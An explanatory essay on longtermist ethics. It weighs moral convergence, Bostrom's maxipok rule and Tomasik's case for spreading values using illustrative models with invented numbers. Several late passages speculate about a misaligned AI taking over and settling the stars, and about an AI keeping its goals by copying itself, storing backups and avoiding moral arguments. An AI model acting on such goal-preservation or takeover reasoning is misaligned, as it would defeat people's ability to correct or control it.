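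The most specific mechanism proposed for convergence is that good experiences reveal their own goodness. Forethought describes a view called "meta-ethical hedonism", on which goodness is a property of conscious experiences. On this view, someone who has a good experience is directly acquainted with its goodness and so becomes more likely to believe that it is good, much as it is difficult to imagine being in intense pain without believing that one is in pain. Humans, aliens and conscious AIs could then all learn what is good by trying things out. The working document's author favours this view, and adds that people who were generally motivated to do right would then produce more of the good experiences. The author also claims to be "almost certainly wrong about metaethics and normative ethics".

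If the view is correct, it explains how people could hit a narrow target, which an appeal to shared human nature does not. But they would have to explore widely to do so. In the document's example, some unusual state of matter might support experiences a hundred times better than any others, and a civilisation that never tried it would miss almost all of the available value. The best experiences might also be impossible for a human to have while remaining human, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be a person without ceasing to be a bat. Someone who learns firsthand that an experience is good may still not care about creating it for anyone else.

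Even if moral antirealism is true, all minds might still converge on valuing whatever experiences they find most attractive. Forethought's notes point out that people already value things that don't attract them in that sense, such as gruelling exercise and sad films.

### Which odds the arguments support

One argument that convergence is extremely unlikely does not rely on metaethics. The excellent ways of organising matter are an astronomically small share of all the possible ways, so it would take extraordinary evidence to believe that people will choose one of them. *Should we expect moral convergence?* raises this argument and answers it with the example of a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a prior probability of one in 52 factorial, or about one in 10⁶⁸, yet a glance at the cards is enough to make someone confident of the order. People select futures for reasons, so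 the number of possible futures is little evidence of which one they will choose.

Very low odds of convergence are also hard to defend because the odds, c, are an average over all the metaethical views that might be true, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to there being a strong pull towards the moral truth, and thinks civilisation would converge half the time if there were. Then c is at least 5%, even if convergence is impossible on every other view. To get c down to one in a billion, she would have to give less than one chance in a hundred million to any view on which convergence has a one-in-ten chance. Nothing in the debate about free parameters or alien truths justifies that much confidence. The working document expresses reservations about this kind of reasoning, because it can keep a probability at 1% only on the ground that a lower number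 would seem overconfident. That is a good reason not to treat 1% as a measured value, but it doesn't make one in a billion more credible.

High odds of convergence are hard to justify because several things must all go right. There must be a common destination, people with power must find it, they must be motivated to act on it, and nothing, such as an early lock-in, can prevent them. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of convergence, c, is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. That is still too low for a point of survival to be worth more than a point of convergence in the illustrative model, which requires c to exceed 80%. A point of survival is worth more than a point of value without convergence once c passes about 44%, which would require roughly an 81% chance at each step. The arguments from wealth, selection and past progress do not support chances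 this high, since none of them gives much reason to think that the values that win will be the correct ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call WAM-convergence unlikely but don't give a probability. MacAskill does estimate the expected value of the future given survival (K in the model). In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer analysis. Part of that value comes from compromise between people who never agree, so his implied odds of full convergence must be lower than K, provided that futures without convergence have positive value on average.

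Someone persuaded that experience reveals its own goodness could reasonably give a much higher estimate, perhaps 30%, while someone nearly sure that moral realism is false might say 1%. These estimates differ almost entirely because of how strongly each person believes that very different minds would be drawn towards the moral truth, and no historical or survey evidence yet measures that pull.

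## If convergence is likely: secure survival and leave the rest to later generations

Securing survival is more valuable the more likely a surviving civilisation is to find the correct moral view and act on it. In the illustrative model, whose starting values are invented, raising the chance of survival (S) by 0.001 is worth 0.0009 if the probability of convergence (c) is 0.9, 0.0005 if it is 0.5 and 0.00001 if it is 0.01. A project that cuts extinction risk by that amount is therefore worth ninety times as much to someone who puts c at 0.9 as to someone who puts it at 0.01.

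The remaining room for improvement also matters. Removing every risk to survival would add (1 − S) × K, where K is the value of the future given survival. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add S × (1 − K). If S is 0.8 and K is 0.9, these gains are 0.18 and 0.08; if K is 0.5 instead, they are 0.10 and 0.40. The first gain is larger exactly when K is larger than S. In this model, then, survival is the bigger problem only if civilisation is more likely to converge, given that it survives, than it is to survive.

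Convergence would also address one of MacAskill's worries about survival work, which is that a civilisation that narrowly escapes destruction is probably worse than average. Its poor start matters much less if it would still end up with the correct view.

### Bostrom's maxipok principle

The best-known argument for putting survival first comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in settling it means fewer such lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians should care about safety rather than speed, because extinction would lose all of a very long future and delay only a small part of it. They should therefore maximise the probability that settlement eventually happens.

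He later proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, for anyone acting out of impersonal concern. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Following it therefore means trying to prevent a permanent global tyranny as well as extinction.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the size of the future supports work on anything that affects humanity's long-term potential, not only on existential risk. Many actions might affect that potential without preventing a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. One reason he gave to expect this is that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning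 that they would get closer and closer to the best course, wherever they began.

Maxipok depends on convergence. In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve something like 90%. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or falls in. If civilisations behave like this, nobody needs to make a surviving civilisation somewhat better, because it will improve by itself.

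### Whether futures fall into two classes

To test the argument, MacAskill and Assadi restate both the rule and the assumption behind it. They define maxipok more precisely as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. Existential impact is the part of an action's value that comes from making existential catastrophe less likely. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. If this is right, people can rank their options by existential impact alone and lose very little.

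They call the underlying assumption Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, whatever we do, the probability distribution of this difference has two strong peaks, one near zero and one at some high value, with very little in between.

Maxipok then follows if people can meaningfully change the chance that the future falls in the low group, and if differences within each group are tiny compared with the gap between them. Suppose every catastrophic future is worth between 0 and 0.01 and every other future between 0.97 and 1. Improving a good future adds at most 0.03, while turning a catastrophic future into a good one adds at least 0.96.

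At face value, Dichotomy looks false, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. Dichotomy would hold under convergence only if dictators converged too, but the immortal dictator MacAskill and Assadi imagine could ignore the moral truth or avoid learning it.

The case for putting survival first does not require civilisations to converge on anything good. If cultural evolution pushed all of them towards the same mediocre form, surviving futures would still be about equally valuable. The working document *Should we expect moral convergence?* describes a version of this called the power convergence hypothesis, in which civilisations end up optimising for something like economic power or population size, which has little to do with the correct view. In the model, K might then be stuck at 0.1. A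 gain of 0.001 in survival would be worth only 0.0001, but survival would still come first because nothing else could be improved. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary pressure is this strong, since future people will probably understand it well enough to coordinate against it.

Their more general objection is that different groups may divide up the future. Space settlement could leave groups with different values in control of separate regions, sized roughly in proportion to each group's power at the time. If some groups pursue what is best and others do not, the future could be worth anything from 0% to 100% of the best one, depending on how much each group controls. Slightly enlarging the share held by people with better values would then permanently improve the future, though the change would be too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe. Individuals may likewise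 divide their resources between their own interests, good causes and misguided ones.

Dividing the future among independent groups quickly removes the two peaks. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of achieving full value and otherwise achieves none. With one group, the future is worth either 0 or 1. With ten equal and independent groups, the total has only about a 2% chance of falling within 0.1 of either extreme.

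But division among very many groups could bring back a different version of Dichotomy. With a thousand independent groups, nearly all surviving futures would cluster between 0.45 and 0.55, while extinction would be worth zero. If nobody could move that cluster, avoiding extinction before the division would again be what mattered. This defence requires that no common influence affects the groups. If a change before settlement, such as better moral education or more honest AI advisers, raised each group's chance from 50% to 55%, the whole cluster would move up by 0.05.

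Some defenders of maxipok also object that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim than Bostrom made. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, and it should be compared with other rules people might follow. Rival governments might also find it much easier to agree to avoid ending the world than to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. On a weaker version of Dichotomy, *most* lasting moves away from the best futures would destroy more than 90% of civilisation's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Division of resources shows that there are exceptions, but not how common they are.

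### The world-government example

An action can also reduce existential risk but make the future worse. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, forming a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces civilisation's value by 5% at all future times. Under maxipok, governments should form it anyway.

The precise version of maxipok fails here too. Refusing is the best choice, yet it achieves none of the available existential impact, far short of 88%. A world government could still be worth having if the danger were greater. With the same 5% loss, the two choices would be equally good at an initial risk of 5%, and the government would be better at any higher risk.

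Someone who expects convergence might deny that the 5% loss would last. If people under the world government would eventually discover that authoritarian control was wrong and abolish it, they would lose only the value of the period before then, which could be negligible over billions of years. In the model, let c be 0.9. Refusing to form the government is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. If the government leaves the odds of convergence unchanged, forming it is worth 0.9, and maxipok gives the right answer. But if its control over what people may say and think reduces those odds by 5%, forming it is worth only 0.855, and maxipok gives the wrong answer. So even when convergence is likely, the government is a good idea only if it leaves the odds of convergence unaffected, which is harder to believe of an institution that reduces moral diversity.

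### Near-best futures without convergence

People who doubt convergence could still put survival first if they thought most surviving futures would be near the best anyway. Suppose, in the model, that convergence has only a 10% chance but a future without it is worth 0.9, so K is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91. A gain of 0.001 in survival is then worth 0.00091, while the same gain in the odds of convergence is worth only 0.00008, because convergence would raise the value of a surviving future by just 0.1.

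In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia", a picture of the future that many people find natural. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the value of the best possible future this would achieve.

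To answer that, they use gambles to compare the value of whole futures. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future with at least half its value is "mostly great", and one with at least 90% is a near-best future, or eutopia.

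By this measure, the claim that most good-looking futures fall far short is quite strong. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, we should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but they still conclude that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

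Their first reason is that one mistake can remove much of a future's value without its inhabitants noticing. On most moral views, the present world already contains such a mistake. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die every year from easily preventable diseases. In both cases, ordinary life continues despite what the critics consider a moral catastrophe.

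Greater wealth would not necessarily correct such mistakes. If total wellbeing is what counts, a happy civilisation that stays in the solar system might achieve less than a billionth of what a larger one could, although nobody in it would feel that anything was missing. People might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give votes to so many digital minds that they displace human values some moral views consider essential. A liberal society could ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. The first people to reach other star systems might claim them all, but dividing them equally could give many to people who waste them. There is often no cautious option that every reasonable view would accept.

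Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future of identical clones would then score badly, however happy and free they were. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the expected product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which they use as the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. These assumptions imply that only about 1.5% of futures would be mostly great.

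A mostly great future is more likely than the model implies if getting one factor right makes the others more likely to go right. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well may also handle population size and the division of space well. But even in the extreme case, where all five factors always take the same value, only about 13% of futures would be mostly great, which is nearly nine times the share in the original model.

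Common-sense utopia may also seem better than it is because people judge it from the present. Someone who longs for a better job often thinks it would make life almost perfect, then gets it and wants more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect people would revise their view of the ideal society in the same way if they came close to it. They also note that this comparison can mislead, since future people might engineer their preferences to be satisfied with very little of what was possible.

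### Views on which enough is enough

Someone with low enough standards might not worry about the list of possible mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it does not. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

If value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, scale alone makes it hard to come close to the best feasible future. Humanity could potentially influence about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible future's value. Settling all of those galaxies would not be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy are probably far more valuable than others.

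An easygoing view therefore needs a limit on how good things can get. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this limit has to fall within a fairly small range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the world is not near it already. If the world were already near the limit, humanity would have little more to gain by surviving.

The effect of the limit also depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, anything humans do probably makes only a tiny difference to the total, because so many alien civilisations are likely to exist beyond our reach. Over such a small change, even a curve that flattens as it rises is almost straight, so for human purposes value would again increase roughly in proportion to resources. This view also oddly implies that what we ought to do today could depend on how well ancient societies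 or distant aliens fared.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, in which case it matters how the view combines good and bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that adds up goods and bads separately, applies a limit to each total and then combines them. Suppose that this view treats goods and bads symmetrically, and that one star system of common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the limit on goods. If a civilisation spread across all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems and one part in 10²² of what it created was bad, the bad things would add up to a whole star system's worth, enough to cancel half the achievable value. The civilisation would need to eliminate bad things almost completely, so the target is narrow after all.

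Subtracting the bads from the goods *before* applying the limit does make a view easygoing. But if a million galaxies of good things were exactly balanced by a million galaxies of bad things, adding one solar system of common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. It is strange that so small a change could make such a large difference. If badness has no limit, a view like this may even favour extinction.

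These objections narrow the options but don't rule them out. Someone may find it stranger that a wonderful civilisation should count for almost nothing than that a small addition could tip the balance. She can then put survival first without believing in convergence. For everyone else, *No Easy Eutopia* makes the priority of survival depend on whether people will aim at the target.

### If only the best use of resources counts

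Putting survival first can also be defended from the opposite idea. Suppose the best use of resources is thousands of times more valuable than almost anything else people would do with them, a hypothesis MacAskill and Assadi call "extremity of the best". Then people will either find that use and devote themselves to it, or achieve almost none of the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi call the unknown best product "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy.

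Their precise test compares the best uses of resources with the other beneficial uses that future people are likely to make of them. The hypothesis holds if these other uses are on average less than a thousandth as valuable, per unit of resources, as the best uses. The hypothesis is about *likely* uses, so the fact that most *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless does not support it.

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. In psychophysics, however, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work similarly.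 Both could be true if the increases are modest within one kind of experience and the differences between kinds are huge.

People's choices offer some evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by nearly ten years of neutral existence. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so if the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better, the three days would be the better choice. Most people probably wouldn't choose them. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience, and there was no evolutionary reason for humans to have the greatest joys a mind could have. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the hypothesis.

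They also argue that the hypothesis would not support Dichotomy for long, because some groups might produce valorium while others did not. The hypothesis is also hard to use as a defence of survival work in particular, because failing to produce valorium would itself be an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, we should therefore make valorium more likely, which in the model means raising c rather than S. If S is 0.8 and survivors have a 1% chance of choosing the best use, raising that chance by 0.001 is worth eighty times as much as raising S by 0.001. Extremity of the best makes survival the priority only if survivors will probably choose well already, or if nobody now can affect their choice.

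### If only extinction has lasting effects

Some people defend the claim that nobody now can affect the choice. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has a strong intuition that it is extremely hard to affect the distant future predictably. The effects of most actions disappear within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. In the model, this would mean that people can raise S but not K, so survival would come first even if K were low.

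A planner who accepts this should also change maxipok. Many existential catastrophes leave a civilisation in place, so MacAskill and Assadi think the argument supports only the narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives. If the effects of every dictatorship eventually fade, preventing a dictatorship has no special long-term value. MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise, because they think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as civilisation is to go extinct.

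Preventing extinction does not always have a permanent effect either. Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, points out that if the risk stays high, preventing extinction today only delays it. Suppose that every century carries a 10% risk. Civilisation will last nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk adds only one more. If there were no risk after this century, removing this century's risk would add 10% of the future that civilisation could expect if it survived this century, however long. Many people expect the risk to fall because humanity will spread across space, out of reach of any single disaster. But Millwood notes that spreading out might preserve ideas and social structures just as well as the species.

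Hutchinson ends up unsure. She now gives somewhat more priority to risks that would not kill everyone, though she worries that she is partly following a change of mood among longtermists. At a summit on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked people to rank areas of work. They ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. He warns that only sixteen people answered and that they may not be representative.

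### Successors to humanity

If convergence makes survival valuable, it matters who would converge. Human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, whatever happened afterwards. MacAskill notes that special obligations to present people generally favour survival work. But extinction would not be the total loss that the long-term argument for survival assumes if some other species or machine later took humanity's place and found the correct moral view.

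The illustrative model can include this with one more invented number. Let r be the probability that, after a human catastrophe, a successor arises that can achieve as much as humanity could have, and assume the successor has the same odds of convergence. Raising S by 0.001 is now worth 0.001 × (1 − r) × c, because a successor would be expected to recover a fraction r of what humanity would have achieved. With c at 0.9, the value falls from 0.0009 to 0.00045 if r is 0.5, and to 0.00009 if r is 0.9. The last figure is hardly more than the 0.00008 gained by raising L, the value of a future without convergence, by 0.001.

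Whether successors have the same odds depends on why convergence happens. If all rational minds are drawn to moral truths, other species should be too. If humans converge only because they share human instincts, r may be high and extinction still just as great a loss, because the successors would want something else.

*Should we expect moral convergence?* says there is a significant chance that higher intelligence would evolve again on Earth if humans died out and other mammals remained. MacAskill goes further in a reply to Hutchinson, saying that a technologically capable species would probably evolve. Earth has produced such a species only once, so there is little evidence for an exact probability. The new species would also start perhaps hundreds of millions of years later, and would lose whatever it could have achieved in the meantime. By Bostrom's reasoning, however, a delay matters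 much less than whether anyone settles the universe at all.

This changes which catastrophes deserve the most attention. Suppose two projects would each prevent a 0.1% chance of human extinction, one from a disease that affects only humans and the other from something that kills all complex life. If a successor would have a 50% chance of evolving after the first disaster and no chance after the second, the second project is worth twice as much.

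Aliens would replace humans only if they reached regions that humans could have settled, and would not have used those regions had humans survived. If aliens would use the regions either way, human survival would add little. MacAskill and Assadi's definition of Dichotomy allows for this by counting only the difference that life from Earth makes. Bayesian Investor Blog (2007) notes that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if intelligent life very probably already filled most of the universe. It finds no plausible argument for a probability that high, and suggests that people who assign one may not have considered the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If aliens are too rare to have been noticed, they are also less likely to replace us.

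Artificial successors are harder to set aside, because an AI system that defeated humanity would already be in control and could build its own civilisation. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill expects that AI would go on to settle the stars in essentially all such cases. He therefore sees AI safety as a question of who should guide the future rather than whether there will be one. He also thinks the human species would probably survive a loss of power to AI, though other commenters disagree.

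Defending maxipok by appeal to convergence may weaken the long-term case for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Longtermists usually count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe because they expect the AI to create a future of almost no value. But if AI systems would also converge on the moral truth, as *Should we expect moral convergence?* suggests, and would act on it, a takeover would do far less damage to the long-term future. To keep the case for prevention at full strength, the defender has to explain why humans would converge and AI systems would not.

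If minds discover what is good by experiencing it, AI systems without consciousness could never discover it. An AI system may also be better able than any human to keep its original aims because, as MacAskill and Assadi observe, digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups and check later versions against earlier ones. A system that wanted to keep its present goal would have the same reason as the dictator to avoid moral arguments, and much better means of doing so. Its ability to reason well would then show only that it could learn the moral truth, not that it would.

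In the same reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance, across all these cases, of an event before 2100 that would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. Commenters asked whether this allows for technologies not yet invented, or for mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules), which might kill many other species as well as humans. The estimate also comes from a quick comment rather than a published analysis.

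If it is roughly right, though, and every successor would have the same odds of convergence, the argument for prioritising survival is much weaker. The relevant S is then the chance that any suitable civilisation survives, which would be about 0.99 instead of 0.8. Even with c at 0.9, removing the remaining risk could add at most 0.009 to the expected value of the future, while making convergence certain could add 0.099, eleven times as much.

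## If convergence is very unlikely: spread one's own values or gain influence

Suppose a campaign persuades a few thousand people that the suffering of chickens matters as much as the suffering of dogs. If a surviving civilisation would have discovered this anyway, the campaign only brings the discovery forward. That could greatly help chickens alive in the meantime, but it makes almost no difference over millions of years. If civilisation would never have discovered it, the campaign could matter for as long as those people and their successors have any influence. As convergence becomes less likely, spreading values therefore becomes more valuable and survival work less valuable.

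### The break-even point

The illustrative model gives a rough idea of how unlikely convergence must be before spreading values is the better choice. Suppose a donor can use the same money to raise either the chance of survival (S) by 0.001 or the value of a future without convergence (L) by 0.0001. With the model's invented starting values, the first is worth 0.001 × c and the second is worth 0.8 × (1 − c) × 0.0001. The two are equal when c is about 7.4%, so the donor should fund survival work if c is higher than that and values spreading if it is lower.

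The answer depends heavily on how much harder L is to change than S, and there is no good evidence about that. The break-even odds would be about 44% if the money could raise L by as much as it could raise S, but about 0.8% if it could raise L by only a hundredth as much.

The calculation also assumes that a future without convergence is worth nothing. If L starts at 0.1 instead, an extra 0.001 of survival is worth at least 0.0001, while raising L by 0.0001 is worth at most 0.00008, so survival work is worth more whatever the odds of convergence. With these figures, that holds whenever L is above 0.08. MacAskill expects a surviving future to be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one, which could be above or below 0.08. So, as in the one-in-a-billion case, low odds of convergence favour spreading values only if futures without convergence are worth very little.

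### Tomasik's argument

In 2013, on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik made a mathematical case for spreading values. He imagines Bob, who wants the universe to contain as much as possible of some good thing. Bob decides to work on human survival because he expects a spacefaring civilisation to be able to produce enormous amounts of it. Tomasik compares Bob's reasoning to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future won't be full of them unless somebody wants them.

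In the main example, Bob wants utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people would find a universe full of it boring or worthless. Tomasik lets P be the probability that humans colonise space, which he guesses is above 10% and perhaps above 40%. N people compete to decide what happens there, and U of them support utilitronium. Tomasik guesses that U/N would be below 10% even among rational post-humans. If every competitor has an equal chance of deciding the outcome or gets an equal share of the resources, Bob can expect a fraction U/N of what he hopes for. Tomasik first assumes that Bob values a universe of utilitronium at 1, an empty universe at 0 and everything else at roughly 0. The future is then worth P × U/N to Bob.

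Bob can raise P by X% through work against extinction, or raise U by Y% through winning supporters. The two gains are

X% × P × U/N and Y% × P × U/N

so he should choose whichever percentage is larger. Tomasik thinks an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1%. A similar organisation promoting utilitronium might plausibly achieve a Y of 1%, 5% or 10%.

His first reason is neglectedness. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, if only for their own and their children's sake. Governments already pay for biosecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, and Tomasik expects them to do more as smaller disasters occur. Hardly anyone promotes utilitronium, so its advocates can begin with the people who are easiest to persuade. This advantage disappears as a view becomes common. If 50 million of the 500 million people competing to shape the future already supported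 utilitronium, 50,000 new supporters would increase their number by only 0.1%.

Tomasik also thinks values are easier to change than humanity's chance of survival. Organisms have to learn about the real world to stay alive, which pushes them towards intelligence. He sees no comparable pressure towards the things he cares about, and notes that tastes in fashion, theology and ethics have changed repeatedly. If advocates do nothing, he expects their values to stay confined to a tiny minority or vanish.

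He then drops the assumption that other futures are worthless. If E is the value to Bob of a future without utilitronium, survival work is worth approximately

(X/Y) × [1 + E/(U/N)]

times as much as values spreading. With U/N at one in 100,000 and E at one in 10,000, the part in square brackets is 11, so survival work is better only if X is more than an eleventh of Y. But there would then be just 5,000 supporters among 500 million competitors, and Tomasik finds it easy to imagine that Y is a thousand times X or more.

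But the supporters' share of the future is tiny, so even a large percentage increase adds little, and the result depends heavily on E. If Y is 10%, 500 new supporters join the original 5,000, and their share of the future rises by one part in a million. If X is 0.1%, survival work is better if E exceeds about 0.001. Tomasik guesses that E is probably below that. His conclusion therefore holds only if utilitronium is at least about a thousand times better than whatever else people would create. This assumption resembles the "extremity of the best" hypothesis, which MacAskill and Assadi neither accept nor reject.

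Some people who find no obvious flaw in this mathematics still think that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value. They complain that the numbers come from intuition instead of evidence about how values change. The argument also gives little support to the causes advocates pursue. So many people already care about animals that increasing the number who do by 10% would be hard, and nobody seemed to be promoting utilitronium. One critic adds that survival is more urgent, with perhaps a 20% chance that civilisation collapses in the next hundred years. Working on survival is also a hedge, because people with very different values all want civilisation to survive, and a longer future gives them more time to find the right values.

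The hedge is worth much less if convergence is very unlikely, because civilisation would probably not use the extra time to find the right values. The critic's hope that compassion will keep spreading without much help is also worth much less. Both are reasons to doubt that c is low, and they don't help someone who has already concluded that it is. The point about urgency depends on extinction being much more likely than an early lock-in of bad values. But even if civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, AI might serve one group's values in a good part of that 80%. When a commenter pointed this out, the critic admitted not having thought it especially likely.

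### Whether new values would last

In Tomasik's formula, U/N is the share of supporters in the far future, and people persuaded today may have no successors by then. He accepts that his values will very likely be lost to chance or evolutionary pressure, but he relies on the possibility that, within the next few centuries, a single dominant power emerges and finds a way to preserve its goals. Distant regions of space could also preserve different goals if nobody could conquer them.

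Advocates therefore need their influence to last only until lock-in. Suppose half of that influence disappears every 25 years. A quarter will be left if lock-in comes in 50 years, but only about 0.4% if it comes in 200. Values spreading is much more attractive to someone who expects lock-in soon, provided the campaign reaches the people whose values will become permanent.

Christiano once guessed that winning another 10% of the world over to his values would make the future less than 1% more valuable through its effect on far-future values, a discount of at least tenfold. Tomasik's 50,000 new supporters among 500 million people would have 0.0001 of the total influence. If that influence lasts and they use it perfectly, L rises by 0.0001, as the break-even calculation assumes. With a tenfold discount, L rises by 0.00001, and the break-even odds fall from 7.4% to 0.8%.

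Values might also return to an equilibrium after advocacy shifts them. Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaign against gay people may have produced more gay-rights activists. He thinks concern for animals is less likely to provoke such a reaction, since people who disagree with it rarely organise to promote the opposite. New supporters may also recruit others, so the effect of a campaign could grow. He takes the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism as a sign that values don't simply return to where they were.

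These historical changes are weaker evidence if technology caused them. Industrialisation might have ended slavery without any abolitionists. Baumann thinks technology and values probably influence each other, and that concern for animals, for instance, speeds up the development of cultured meat. That is plausible, but a donor still wouldn't know how much of a particular campaign's effect will last. Animal charities already find it difficult to measure whether their campaigns make people eat less meat, and it would be harder to measure whether those people's grandchildren will have different values.

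Baumann also argues that advocacy can be worthwhile even if the values it spreads don't last. Someone who becomes an altruist today might help to shape advanced AI in the coming decades, which could have permanent effects even if the general distribution of values later returned to what it would have been without the advocacy. He likes that this requires few detailed predictions, since altruists can respond to whatever happens. It still requires that people with better values act better. As a possible counterexample, he mentions animal rights advocates who support wilderness preservation, since wild animals may suffer a great deal.

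If advocacy works this way, it partly serves to recruit people for other projects, including survival work, so its value depends less on whether convergence is likely.

### Whether the values are right

An advocate may also be promoting the wrong values. If they have a 50% chance of being right, and mistaken values would do neither good nor harm, the expected gain is halved and the break-even odds fall from 7.4% to 3.8%. If mistaken values would instead do as much harm as correct ones would do good, a 60% chance of being right leaves a fifth of the original gain, and the break-even odds fall to 1.6%. At a 50% chance of being right, the expected gain is then zero.

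*Should we expect moral convergence?* includes an early reader's comment that if convergence is very unlikely, our own moral views are probably not on the right track either, so we are badly placed to say what a good future would be. A moral realist has trouble answering this. If she thinks that someone who reflects carefully has a 1% chance of finding the moral truth, then her own chance is also 1% unless she has a special reason to trust herself, and the break-even odds fall to about 0.08%. Being unusually thoughtful gives her little extra reason to trust herself. One critic of values spreading claims to have reflected more carefully than perhaps 99.9% of people, but about seven million people have still reflected as carefully, and many of them disagree.

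The early reader suggests we could aim for a future that goes well *in expectation*, given our uncertainty about morality. An advocate following this advice would mostly promote concerns common to many moral views. She would be reluctant to promote something like utilitronium, which is ideal according to one theory but a waste according to most others.

An antirealist is in a better position, because her present values are probably a better guide than a stranger's to what she would value after ideal reflection. Values spreading makes most sense for someone who cares about what she values now, even knowing that those values came from her genes and upbringing. It makes less sense for someone who most wants the future to contain whatever thoughtful people would agree on.

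### Advocacy as a contest

Almost anyone with an unusual goal could use Tomasik's argument. He applies it to people who want the universe to contain as much knowledge, complexity or cheesecake as possible, and to Christians who might want to simulate vast numbers of tiny minds that regard Jesus as their saviour. If they all follow it, they compete for the same supporters and neglect survival, which they all need.

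In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) thinks it far-fetched that anyone could change society's long-term values on purpose, but his main objection is that doing so would not be particularly desirable. The post *Considerations for growing the pie* reproduces several of his arguments. People with different values can use their resources either to enlarge the whole pie or to get a larger slice for themselves. They would all be better off if everyone worked to enlarge the pie.

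In an invented example of the difficulty, two groups with different values can each spend a budget on survival or advocacy. If a group spends its budget on survival, each group gains 2. If it spends its budget on advocacy, it gains 3 and the other group loses 3.

| | Other group works on survival | Other group advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Your group works on survival | You gain 4 | You lose 1 |
| Your group advocates | You gain 5 | You gain 0 |

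The two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other group does, yours gets 1 more by advocating. But if both advocate, each gets nothing instead of the 4 it would have had if neither did.

Christiano would often cooperate in such a dilemma even without realistic hope that the other side will reciprocate. He imagines playing against a perfect copy of himself, created a few seconds earlier. The copy will almost certainly choose whatever he chooses, so he does better by cooperating. He then asks how much earlier the copy would have to be created before he should stop cooperating. He also thinks that people who did not know which values they would end up with would all want everyone to increase the total to be shared. Two of his other reasons don't depend on decision theory. Projects that most people approve of get help more easily, and he wants to give some weight to what other people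 would value on reflection, even where he would disagree.

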